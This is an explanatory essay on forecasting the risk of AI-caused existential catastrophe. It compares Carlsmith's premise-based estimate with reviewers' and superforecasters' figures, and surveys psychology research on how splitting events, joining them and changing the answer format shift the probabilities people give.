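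A power-seeking AI could still cause a catastrophe if one of the premises were false, so Carlsmith calls the product a lower bound. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. A company might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or a system that doesn't meet the APS definition might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The larger figure still leaves out AI catastrophes without power-seeking systems, such as those in which AI gives the wrong people too much power.

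In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new probabilities for the premises. Expecting APS systems sooner can't explain the whole increase, because even certainty about the first premise would raise the product only to 7.9%. Small changes across several premises would be enough. Adding 10 points to each of the first five would raise the product to 12%, and subtracting 10 points from each would lower it to 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%.

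### The multiple-stage fallacy

An estimate this sensitive to its inputs can go badly wrong if someone makes the same small mistake at every step. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argues that people who split an event into a long series of stages usually make such mistakes and end up with a probability that is too low. He calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*.

One mistake is failing to take the earlier premises fully into account. Suppose someone thinks governments are equally likely to prove competent or incompetent at handling dangerous AI, and wants the probability of two successive failures. Each failure has a 10% chance if governments are competent and a 90% chance if they are incompetent, so the first failure has a 50% chance. That failure would be strong evidence of incompetence, raising the chance of a second to 82%. The probability of both is therefore 50% times 82%, or 41%.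 A careless forecaster who ignores this evidence would multiply 50% by 50% and get 25%.

People may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. If ten premises each have a 98% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 82%. Someone who puts each at only 90% will get 35%.

The third mistake is forgetting other paths to the same outcome. Carlsmith avoids it by calling his product a lower bound, but a reader who remembers only "5%" may still make it.

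Carlsmith discusses all three, and as a partial check he added an appendix that structures the argument in other ways. One version has only three premises: that APS systems are feasible (65%), that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35%), and that the dangerous ones disempower humanity catastrophically (20%). The product is 4.6%, which he reports as about 5%.

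If the number of premises had been lowering Carlsmith's estimate, the shorter version should have given a higher figure, but it gave a slightly lower one. This technically breaks the subset rule, because the shorter version drops the premise about incentives and so describes a broader event. The discrepancy is only half a percentage point, though, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that much precision. The exercise is also not a strong test, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises, tried to keep his answers consistent, and doubted that the reformulations did much to remove bias.

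In two other versions, he worded the premises positively, as reasons why things will be fine. For example, he gave a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible and a 20% chance that, if they are, there won't be strong incentives to build them. These versions give about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. He meant them to expose framing effects, since a person might judge "we will be fine" differently from "we are doomed". But nearly every figure is 100% minus the matching figure in the original, so the results had to agree.

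Nate Soares of MIRI, one of the report's outside reviewers, wanted a more radical change. He thinks survival requires a series of things to go right, so the argument for survival should be the one with many steps. In Carlsmith's positive versions, by contrast, any single piece of good news is enough for safety. If humanity instead had to get six things right, with an 80% chance at each given success on the earlier ones, its chance of getting all six right would be about 26%.

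Such an argument has the same weaknesses in reverse. Someone reluctant to give high probabilities will make survival look too unlikely, and humanity might survive without getting all six things right. So the choice of outcome to break into steps can matter as much as the number of steps.

### The reviewers' figures

Open Philanthropy asked various people to review the report, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects the probabilities of twelve who agreed to publish them. Their overall figures for catastrophe by 2070 run from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of just under 3%. Reviewers could give an overall figure that differed from the product of their probabilities for the premises. The products below are calculated from their published answers, for comparison with the overall figures.

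| Reviewer | Product of premises | Overall figure |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wallace (gave no figure for the last premise) | 1.7% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2.3% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 9.0% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 11.4% | 12% |
| Lifland | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 43.5% | 65% |
| Soares (merged several premises) | 76.7% | over 77% |

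The twelfth reviewer, an anonymous computer scientist, skipped a premise and gave an overall figure below 0.001%.

Most of these reviewers probably got their overall figure by multiplying, and at least some must have, because nobody's unaided guess would be 0.00002%. The close agreement in most rows therefore isn't evidence that people's direct judgements match the product of their separate probabilities.

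Daniel Kokotajlo is the exception, with an overall figure 21.5 points higher than his product. He and Soares were the only two reviewers to raise the multiple-stage fallacy as a worry. Both of his numbers can be right, because the product is only a lower bound. But if other paths accounted for the whole difference, power-seeking AI would have to cause a catastrophe in 38% of the futures in which at least one of the six premises is false. That seems high, given that in many of those futures nobody can build APS systems by 2070. More likely, Kokotajlo thought his figures for the premises understated the danger even along the path they describe.

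Eli Lifland gave 30% for the catastrophe Carlsmith describes and 35–40% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI through any route. He also shared some of Soares's concern about structure. He thought that asking how catastrophe could happen, rather than what success would require, leads people to underrate the problem of having many actors who could each make a fatal mistake.

### The superforecasters' direct answer

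Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters who had no part in writing the report to estimate the probabilities of the same premises. Open Philanthropy paid $231,000 for the work, which also included forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Twenty-one superforecasters reviewed the report, first alone and then on a shared platform where they could question each other's views. Other superforecasters added forecasts on the platform. Carlsmith published the final figures, which are the medians of everyone's latest forecasts in May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

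| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Direct answer for all six | – | 1% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower probabilities to the last three. Their direct estimate of the total risk was about five times the product of their median estimates for the premises.

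The final premise doesn't explain this. Carlsmith was less inclined to defer to the forecasters on that premise because he considers it largely a matter of ethics, but even at 100% it would raise the product to only 0.5%, about half the group's direct figure for all six premises. If only the fifth premise changed, it would have to rise from 5% to 24% to bring the product up to 1%.

That fits the multiple-stage fallacy well, but taking medians could also produce it. Suppose three people judge two premises. One gives 90% and 5%, another gives 5% and 90%, and the third gives 5% for both. The median for each premise is 5%, and multiplying the medians gives 0.25%. But multiplying each person's own answers gives 4.5%, 4.5% and 0.25%, so the median product is 4.5%, which is 18 times higher. With different answers, the product of the medians can instead be higher than the median product.

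People often give round numbers such as 1% for small risks, which could also have made the direct answer too high, while a product can fall to 0.2% without anyone having to give that figure. Some forecasters may also have included catastrophes that don't satisfy every premise.

The survey described the multiple-stage fallacy and asked forecasters whether multiplying their probabilities for the premises gave a much different figure from their direct estimate, and in which direction. *Superforecasting the premises* gives no tally of the replies, but it links to a public spreadsheet of individual forecasts from the first stage of the project. Comparing each forecaster's product with their direct estimate could at least rule out the explanation based on medians.

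In answer to a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. Their medians for Carlsmith's other five premises, given that APS systems are feasible by 2070, imply only 0.26%. The two estimates cover quite different events. The 6% estimate has a deadline 130 years later, AGI is probably a higher bar than an APS system (they gave AGI a 40% chance by 2070 and APS systems 80%), and an AGI might escape control without meeting Carlsmith's premises. Still, they again gave a higher probability when the question had no intermediate steps, this time by a factor of 23.

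### Too many steps, or too good a story?

Carlsmith rejects the view that direct answers are better and that forecasters should stop multiplying. He argues that some events need many things to happen, and a person who judges the conclusion in one go may not notice how many. Replying to a critic in a discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he similarly says that leaving a claim whole can hide that it depends on several others.

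This worry is the opposite of Yudkowsky's. A detailed story can seem more likely than it is, as in the conjunction fallacy. Carlsmith had some of this doubt about his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go". He also noted that most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI.

One estimate can contain both errors. A reader who finds the story of an AI takeover gripping may give each step too high a probability, but also avoid probabilities above 90% and overlook other ways a takeover could happen. The errors partly cancel, so the final number might be too high, too low or about right. Alternatively, the reader may give too high a direct estimate because of the story, while multiplying the premises gives too low a figure. That would produce a gap like the one between 0.2% and 1%, with the correct figure somewhere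 between the two.

Both errors make the direct answer higher than the product, so a researcher can't tell from the gap alone which one caused it. To separate them, the researcher would need to vary the number of steps and the amount of detail independently.

To test the effect of splitting a scenario into steps, everyone would read the same full account of how a takeover might happen. They would then be randomly assigned to give one probability for the whole story or to judge it in three, six or twelve parts. Since everyone knows the same details, the story's appeal can't explain a difference between the groups. If the product of the parts' probabilities falls steadily as the number of parts rises, splitting is lowering the answers.

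To test the effect of the detail, one random group would give the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 after reading only that phrase, and another would read the six-step story and give the probability that all of it comes true. Neither group would multiply anything. The second event is narrower, so a higher answer from the second group would suggest that the story is misleading people. ESPAI's loss-of-control question is a weak version of this test, with a few words instead of a story, and respondents did give higher probabilities for the narrower event. Carlsmith's reviewers and the superforecasters can't supply either comparison, because they had all read the report and judged its premises.

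Even these experiments would show only that an answer depends on something it shouldn't. Finding out which method is more accurate requires questions whose answers people can later check, such as whether a company will release a particular model, a regulator will investigate it and a court will impose a fine, all within two years.

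## Experiments on splitting events, joining events and changing the answer format

Nobody seems to have run these experiments on AI catastrophes, but since the 1970s psychologists have run similar ones on car trouble, causes of death and terrorism. They usually give different versions of a question to different groups and compare the answers. Routes to AI catastrophe are rarely mutually exclusive, but psychologists can choose parts that are, so that overlap can't explain why the probabilities of the parts add up to more than the probability of the whole.

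### Splitting an event into parts

In a well-known early study, *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of possible reasons why a car won't start and asked how often each was the cause. One group saw six named reasons and a line for "all other problems". Another group saw the same diagram with three of the named reasons removed.

| Reason the car won't start | Full list | Shortened list |
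|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% |
| Starting system | 20% | – |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% |
| Ignition system | 14% | – |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% |
| Vandalism | 5% | – |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% |

Leaving faulty ignitions out of a diagram doesn't make them rarer, so the second group should have given "all other problems" about 47%, the first group's 8% plus its figures for the three missing reasons. They gave it 14%, and most of the difference went to the reasons still shown. Experienced mechanics also paid too little attention to what was missing. When the researchers presented one reason as two, people gave it a larger share.

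A survey that lists some AI routes and a line for "other" could have the same problem. In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, respondents gave "other" a mean of 25%, more than any of the five named scenarios. The respondents worked on AI risk and may have had particular unlisted scenarios in mind. The experiment with cars suggests even 25% could be too low.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can bring different amounts of evidence to mind. They call this evidence *support*, written s, and give a formula for the judged probability that A is true rather than B:

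P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking an event tends to increase its support, because the list of parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes the parts more vivid. Suppose "AI causes human extinction" has a support of 1 and "AI does not cause human extinction" has a support of 19. The judged probability is then 1/20, or 5%. If mentioning loss of control, misuse and war raises the first figure to 2 and leaves the second at 19, the probability rises to 2/21, or 9.5%, even though the person has learned nothing new about AI.

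The formula also implies that the answers for an event and its opposite should sum to 100%, because swapping A and B only changes whose support is in the numerator. With three or more possibilities, the sum can be higher, because people compare each one with "everything else", a vague description that brings too little to mind.

Tversky and Koehler tested the theory by asking 120 Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. Those who judged the probabilities for a randomly chosen death gave these average answers.

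| Cause of death | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Heart disease | 22% |
| Cancer | 18% |
| Other natural causes | 33% |
| Sum of the three | 73% |
| Natural causes, judged as a whole | 58% |

The three parts are mutually exclusive and cover every natural cause, so their estimates should have added up to 58%. The sum was about a quarter higher. The excess was smaller when students instead estimated the percentage of all deaths due to each cause. *Support Theory* reports this difference between judgements of probability and frequency more generally.

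The true figure for natural causes was about 92%, so the students' sum was closer to the truth than their direct answer. They erred by thinking of too few natural deaths when they considered the category as a whole. When estimates for the parts add up to more than the estimate for the total, at least one of them is wrong, but the parts aren't necessarily too high.

### Naming the parts or judging them separately

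In the study of deaths, splitting an event meant that the students both read the names of its parts and gave each part its own number. Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997), in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring*, tested these two changes separately. For example, they compared answers for "homicide", for "homicide by an acquaintance or a stranger", and for each kind of homicide on its own.

They found that both steps can raise the answer. Naming the parts can make people think of more cases, even if they still give a single number. Giving separate numbers can raise the sum further, which the 1994 version of the theory didn't allow for. Rottenstreich and Tversky therefore changed its assumptions to:

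s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Surveys of AI risk mostly involve the second step, because they ask for a number for each route. Researchers could remove that step by asking for a single probability of extinction "through loss of control, misuse, war or any other effect of AI". If the answer were higher than for "extinction from AI", overlap between the routes couldn't explain the difference, because no probabilities would have been added together.

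*Are Risk Assessments of a Terrorist Attack Coherent?* (Mandel, 2005) also found this kind of increase. Across four experiments, people gave a terrorist attack, a danger then in the news, a higher probability when the question divided it into types of attack. Terrorism is closer to AI catastrophe than car trouble is, because it is frightening and records of past cases don't establish the correct probability.

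Expertise in the subject doesn't seem to prevent subadditivity. In a study by Tversky, Koehler and two colleagues, 52 physicians read about a patient who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged the probability of only one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying within a year of leaving it, living one to ten years, or living longer. Exactly one of these had to happen, so the average answers should have summed to 100%, but they summed to 164%. No individual physician gave contradictory answers, and chance differences between the groups were too small to explain the excess.

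Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises in which specialists thought through detailed scenarios for the future of Canada and of Japan. As they imagined more ways for things to turn out differently, they judged each one more probable, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures ended up summing to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among "foxes", Tetlock's name for people who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, even though foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of the book. The open-mindedness that helps with ordinary forecasts may therefore be a weakness when people are given a long list of scenarios.

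Unpacking an event can also lower the probability people give it. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (2004), Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues compared lists of typical examples with lists of unusual ones. People gave a lower probability for death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease", which names unusual examples, than for death from "disease", even though "any other disease" still covered heart disease and cancer. Naming typical diseases made little difference.

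They suggest that people understand a category through its typical members, and that a list of unusual members stops them from thinking of the typical ones. A question about extinction from AI "poisoning the oceans, setting off volcanoes or acting in any other way" might therefore get lower answers than one that lists no routes. The effect of listing AI routes probably depends on which routes are listed, and respondents may disagree about which are typical.

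### A pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that support can't be the only reason lists affect answers. They propose that people start by giving every listed category the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Their answers therefore depend on how the possibilities are divided into categories, an effect called partition dependence. It can occur even when the categories are ranges of a number, such as a share price, and nobody has forgotten the other values.

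This could matter a lot for small risks. Suppose someone believes an outcome has a 2% chance, but starts from an equal share for each possible outcome and adjusts only nine-tenths of the way to 2%. With two possible outcomes, the equal share is 50%, so they answer 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2%, or 6.8%. With five, the equal share is 20%, so they answer 3.8%. The first answer is almost twice the second, although the person's belief is the same.

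In five studies, Fox and Clemen found partition dependence among both ordinary respondents and leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting probabilities from others. The bias was smaller when people knew more about the subject. It isn't clear what knowing more would mean for human extinction from AI, since someone can know a great deal about training neural networks and still have little basis for judging whether AI will end humanity.

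In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, the mean for each of the five named scenarios was close to an equal share of one-sixth, which could be a sign of partition dependence. But most respondents' own answers were far from equal, and averaging people who favour different scenarios also produces nearly equal means. To test for partition dependence, the researchers could have merged two scenarios for a random half of the respondents and checked whether the merged scenario received as much as the two separate ones combined.

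### Joining two events

The most famous experiment on the conjunction fallacy is about a fictional woman called Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about discrimination. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option is narrower, but 85% chose it.

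Two of their other experiments are more like AI forecasting. In one, some people estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, and others estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that causes such a flood. The estimates for the earthquake were higher, with a geometric mean of 3.1%, compared with 2.2% for the broader event. The earthquake is one route to a deadly flood, so the two questions are related in the same way as the ESPAI questions about loss of control and AI in general.

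The other experiment involved 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul in July 1982. Half judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other half judged the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations that year. The geometric means were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the two events together, more than three times as high. An invasion gives the two countries a reason to break off relations, which makes the combination more convincing, though it is necessarily less probable.

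### Did people understand the question?

Gigerenzer (1991) argues that most of the supposed errors in this research don't violate probability theory. In Linda's case, respondents might reasonably take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, since the other option mentions feminism. They might also take "probable" to mean "plausible given the description", and then the rule about narrower events doesn't apply.

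Tversky and Kahneman had tested some of this themselves. When they changed the first option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still rated the narrower option higher, down from 85%. In a question about a health survey, 65% of respondents gave a higher percentage to men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than to men who had had a heart attack. When the question asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made that mistake. Many people can follow the subset rule when the wording helps them picture one group inside another.

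Gigerenzer's objection is less persuasive when applied to the forecasters in Istanbul. None of them saw both questions, so the mention of Poland in one couldn't have changed the meaning of the other. But this also means that none of them contradicted themselves. A forecaster who hadn't thought of an invasion might have given the suspension a higher probability after being reminded of it.

If so, the mistake was in the shorter question's answer, which was too low because people had overlooked an important route. The same could be true of the ESPAI result for loss of control. The experiments don't show whether the researchers who answered 10% gave too much weight to a familiar story or those who answered 5% overlooked it.

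### Could noise produce the same pattern?

Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, offer an explanation that needs neither vivid stories nor neglected possibilities. They suppose that people estimate a probability by counting examples in memory, and sometimes misread an example. With probability d they count a case where the event happened as one where it didn't, or the reverse. If the true proportion is p, the average answer is then:

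(1 − 2d) × p + d

The misreadings raise the average estimate for rare events, even though they are equally likely in both directions. Suppose two cases in 100 contain an event, and a person misreads 5% of cases. On average, the person will miss 0.1 of the two cases with the event and wrongly count 4.9 of the other 98, so the estimate averages 6.8%.

The next table applies this to three mutually exclusive routes with a probability of 2% each, again with misreadings in 5% of cases.

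| | Without noise | Average answer with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 2% | 6.8% |
| Route B | 2% | 6.8% |
| Route C | 2% | 6.8% |
| Sum of routes | 6% | 20.4% |
| Total, asked directly | 6% | 10.4% |

The sum is nearly twice the total, although the person doesn't tend to favour any route or overlook anything. Noise raises the answer to each question by about 5 points on average, and the routes take three questions while the total takes one. The sum always exceeds the total by d for each route after the first, which makes 10 points here. Surveying more people wouldn't remove this excess, because the noise shifts the average.

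In *The Bayesian Sampler* (2020), Zhu, Sanborn and Chater propose a related account in which people imagine a few cases and then sensibly adjust for the small sample. If the event happens in k of n imagined cases, one version of their model gives an answer of (k + 1)/(n + 2). Someone who imagines ten futures and finds no AI catastrophe would put the total risk at 1/12, or about 8%. They would also answer 1/12 for each of three separate routes to catastrophe, so their answers for the routes would sum to 25%.

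For a single question, a cautious answer like this may be better than 0%. The inconsistency comes from making the same allowance separately for each route. On this account, a median of 5% or 10% could come from people who couldn't imagine the catastrophe at all, though this extrapolates from the model and nobody has tested it on AI risk.

Costello and Watts derive a test from the rule that P(A) + P(B) equals P(A and B) + P(A or B). If all four judgements are equally noisy, the noise should add the same amount to each side on average, so the errors should cancel. They asked people about various kinds of weather, separately and in combination, and found that the two sides were roughly equal, even though many of the people committed the conjunction fallacy. There is no obvious reason why errors caused by vivid descriptions would cancel in this way.

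Rewording a single question can help test support theory against the basic noise model. Support theory predicts that when people give one number for an event, naming its typical parts in the question can raise that number. The basic noise model predicts no change, because the rewording changes neither p nor d. The increases found by Mandel and by Rottenstreich and Tversky therefore favour support theory. If longer questions are harder and so produce more noise, noise could also explain a higher answer for a rare event. For an event more likely than not, however, more noise would lower the answer, while support theory still predicts a rise.

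The conjunction results from Istanbul are hard to explain if both questions are equally noisy. Noise can make one person rate a narrow event above a broad one, but if d is the same for both questions, the broad event still has the higher average. The averages would reverse only if the question about Poland were noisier than the shorter one. Costello and Watts allow for this, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may imagine fewer cases when judging two events together. Noise and the content of the description probably both matter, but a survey that asks each person one version of one question can't measure either.

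### Percentages and "1 in X"

All these effects are small beside one that the Forecasting Research Institute found when it surveyed the public alongside the XPT. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the respondents were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. There were 912 of them, and they first answered in percentages. The institute then went back to the same sample with ten examples of events and their probabilities, including:

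- 1 in 2 that a fair coin lands on tails.
- 1 in 300,000 that lightning kills a given person during their lifetime.
- 1 in 10 million that a random newborn becomes a US president.

It asked respondents to fill in X so that there was a "1-in-X" chance of each catastrophe.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |
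| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |

The figure for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, and the total by a factor of 750,000. Both sets of medians satisfy the subset rule, and AI's apparent share of the total rose only from 40% to 50%. The answers were therefore about equally coherent in both formats, and comparing only the part with the total would not have revealed anything unusual.

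The same people answered both ways, as Karger explained to 80,000 Hours, so this wasn't a randomised comparison. Some may have thought harder the second time, or assumed from the examples that the researchers wanted a tiny number. The follow-up both changed the format and added the examples, so it's impossible to tell from the medians which change mattered.

Karger described a further test in which the institute removed the rarest examples. Several participants then chose the lowest probability left on the list, which suggests that they used the list as a scale. Karger wasn't sure whether they were badly calibrated or just trying to express that the risk is very low.

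The format could matter even without examples. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20 people". Someone who wants to convey a small risk might therefore give a lower probability in the second format. But this effect is unlikely to account for a factor of 600,000. The same paper advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, which the list of examples required respondents to do.

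Other public surveys suggest that the percentages are unstable too. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that in its earlier research the median American put extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. The XPT's public sample gave a median of 2% for the same event and date. Only one of the samples consisted of graduates, but education probably doesn't explain all of the sevenfold difference.

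*Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, which describes a 2018 survey of 395 Americans, also discusses several online studies that Spencer Greenberg ran in 2017 about the chance of human extinction within 50 years. Two of these studies used the same wording and had over 200 participants each, but their medians were 1% and 0.00001%, a difference of a factor of 100,000.

In the 2018 survey, people typed in a percentage, and the median for extinction within 100 years was 5%. Twenty percent of respondents answered 0%, and only 4% gave a number between zero and 1%. Most people evidently don't use that range unless it is one of the options. Replacing "go extinct" with "be wiped out", however, made no significant difference to the answers.

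### Does the result apply to AI researchers?

If researchers responded to the format in the same way, the ESPAI median of 5% would be very weak evidence of what they believe. In AI Impacts' FAQ on its survey, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that they did. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0% or 1%, so an answer of 5% would be hard to explain. Many researchers also gave much higher answers, such as 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if those were failed attempts to express a tiny probability. If many researchers really believe the risk is above 10%, it would also be odd for few to believe it is around 5%.

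The first of these arguments assumes that respondents have a tiny number in mind. Some may only feel that the event is unlikely and look for a percentage to match. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. A journalist asked her for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. By Karger's paraphrase, Khan said that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk, and then gave about 15%. People who use percentages this way could easily write 5% for something they consider very unlikely.

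Grace also points out that if a few examples of rare events are enough to lower people's estimates, learning about such events outside a survey should lower them too. Researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI should then give lower figures than their colleagues, but they gave similar or slightly higher ones. This is useful evidence, though people who find the danger plausible are probably more inclined to think about it, which could hide a drop in their estimates.

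Her remaining objections are about the experiment itself. When she wrote in 2025, she knew of only one study that had observed the effect. Even if others replicate it, the lower answers aren't necessarily better, because a respondent who picks the lowest number on a list hasn't obviously thought more carefully than one who writes 5%.

The size of the effect surprised staff at the Forecasting Research Institute. One employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the institute's announcement of the XPT results, expected it to be weaker among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views on the subject and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities than the public.

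A critic in the same discussion agreed that the new format would affect superforecasters and experts much less than the public, but did not find this reassuring. If it lowered superforecasters' answers by a factor of a thousand and experts' by ten thousand, the results would still be transformed. The critic thought that percentages themselves act as an anchor, since people usually see them in settings such as elections, where the probabilities are between 5% and 95%. Another participant attributed the lower answers more to the examples of rare events than to the format.

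The XPT figures offer some support for the employee's view. Superforecasters put extinction from natural pathogens at 0.0018%, or about 1 in 55,000, and experts put extinction from other natural causes at 0.004%. Both groups were answering in percentages, so the format didn't stop them from giving very small numbers. A superforecaster who gave AI 0.38% could have gone much lower but chose not to. This makes it unlikely that the participants were stuck above 1%, as much of the public seems to be, though the 0.38% might still change in a different format.

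### Trying to find a better format

According to Karger, as of September 2024 the institute hadn't repeated the test with experts or superforecasters. Someone in the online discussion proposed showing one group the rare examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for being killed by lightning, and another group "1 in X" examples of fairly common events, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five. Adding groups for the other two combinations of format and examples, and assigning everyone at random, would show how much of the drop comes from each change.

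Such a test could measure the effect but couldn't show which answer is closer to the truth. For that, researchers need rare events with known probabilities. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts among five topics for the institute's future research. Pavel Atanasov has led an experiment of this kind with the institute. By September 2024 it had answers from a few hundred people, and some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others. Karger warned that these differences might not hold up with more data.

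Karger tried the idea on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, by asking for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger gave as correct. One guess proves little, but here the example of a rare event raised the answer and improved it, so such examples don't always lower people's estimates. Lightning and stings have known death rates, however, and extinction from AI doesn't, so a format that works well for questions about stings may not work for questions about AI.

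The institute has also been testing the effect of framing within LEAP. A researcher there announced this in late 2025, during a dispute about a question that offered three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. A critic thought that even the slowest scenario assumed a lot of progress, and that offering only these three would lead people to expect too much. The researcher replied that respondents had to choose the closest scenario, so the slowest one also covered worlds with less progress. The critic answered that nobody can tell from a single version of a question whether its wording has influenced people.

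The Forecasting Research Institute's post on the ninth wave, which covers catastrophic risk, reports no results from framing tests. A framing test would be especially useful there because experts gave an AI catastrophe a much higher probability under rapid progress than under slow progress, and people who see two scenarios side by side may feel that their answers should differ. Researchers could measure how much of the gap remains by showing each person only one scenario, chosen at random.

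### Which effects experts on AI are likely to share

The effects of splitting are the most likely to carry over to AI risk estimates. Mechanics, physicians and political specialists all showed them on subjects they knew well, and AI specialists get less feedback than any of these groups. Mechanics, for example, find out why a car wouldn't start. The students' sum for natural deaths was 1.26 times their direct answer, and the physicians' probabilities for four outcomes summed to 1.64 times what they should have. A similar excess in an AI survey would not be surprising even if the routes didn't overlap. The ratio could be larger for rare events, because a few percentage points of noise change it more when the total is 5% than when it is 58%.

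Partition dependence should also affect AI risk estimates, mainly when questions list several outcomes and ask people to divide 100% between them. It would tend to raise the figure for any outcome whose probability respondents think is well below an equal share.

How long people spend on a question may matter as much as their expertise. The forecasters in Istanbul gave quick answers at a conference, and ESPAI respondents spent about 15 minutes on the whole survey. AI researchers' forecasts of timing also depend on whether they are asked for dates or for probabilities. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), which reports the first ESPAI round, found this effect on every forecasting question. A conjunction effect is therefore a plausible explanation for the higher answers about loss of control. XPT participants may be less prone to the conjunction effect because they had months to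 think and colleagues to point out mistakes, but Tetlock's scenario exercises give reason to doubt that more thought always helps.

It is much less clear whether the "1 in X" result applies to experts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both experts and superforecasters were substantially more accurate than educated members of the public on the XPT's short-term questions, so they may not share the public's difficulties with numbers. However, Karger says most of the evidence on how to elicit forecasts comes from questions whose true answers lie between 20% and 80%, and skill in that range may not extend to events with a probability of one in a thousand or one in a million. Superforecasters did use very small numbers when they thought a risk was that unlikely. There is no comparable evidence for the thousands of AI researchers behind the ESPAI medians. Asking a random half of them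 for "1 in X" in the next round would be an easy way to get some.

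## Correcting inconsistent estimates, and whether correction makes them more accurate

Researchers can prevent inconsistent estimates by designing questions whose answers have to fit together, or correct them afterwards by adjusting the numbers. Adjustment has a fairly good record on questions with known answers. It is harder to say whether it makes estimates of AI catastrophe more accurate, because nobody can score those yet.

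### Designing questions that fit together

Route probabilities add up to the total if every possible catastrophe belongs on exactly one line of the form. One way to arrange this is a crediting rule, such as "credit the route that began first". A rule like that is hard to apply when a loss of control and a war are developing at the same time, so a form can instead include a line for several routes together. It also needs a line for routes it doesn't name. Someone might fill in such a form like this:

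| Outcome by 2100 | Answer |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe through loss of control alone | 3% |
| Through misuse alone | 2% |
| Through war alone | 1% |
| Through two or more routes together | 3% |
| Through some other route alone | 1% |
| No AI catastrophe | 90% |

The total is 10%, and overlap between routes can't inflate it. But the form gives only a range for how likely each route is to be involved. The probability that loss of control contributes to a catastrophe is between 3% and 6%, depending on how much of the "together" line involves it. An exact figure would require a line for every combination of two or more routes. This is manageable for three named routes, which have four combinations, but six have 57.

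The "other" line is unavoidable because no one can specify in advance all the ways general-purpose AI might fail in open-ended settings. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe how nuclear engineers use fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. This works when engineers can specify the possible failures in advance. People also tend to give "everything else" too low a probability, as the experiment on cars that won't start showed.

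The form can also show respondents the total implied by their route estimates and ask whether it looks right. Someone whose estimates sum to 10%, but who thinks of the risk as 5%, can then decide which numbers to change. Respondents are better placed to make this correction than any formula, because they know what they meant. Researchers should save the first answers, though, or they won't be able to see whether those answers were inconsistent, as happens with the ESPAI question whose answers must total 100%.

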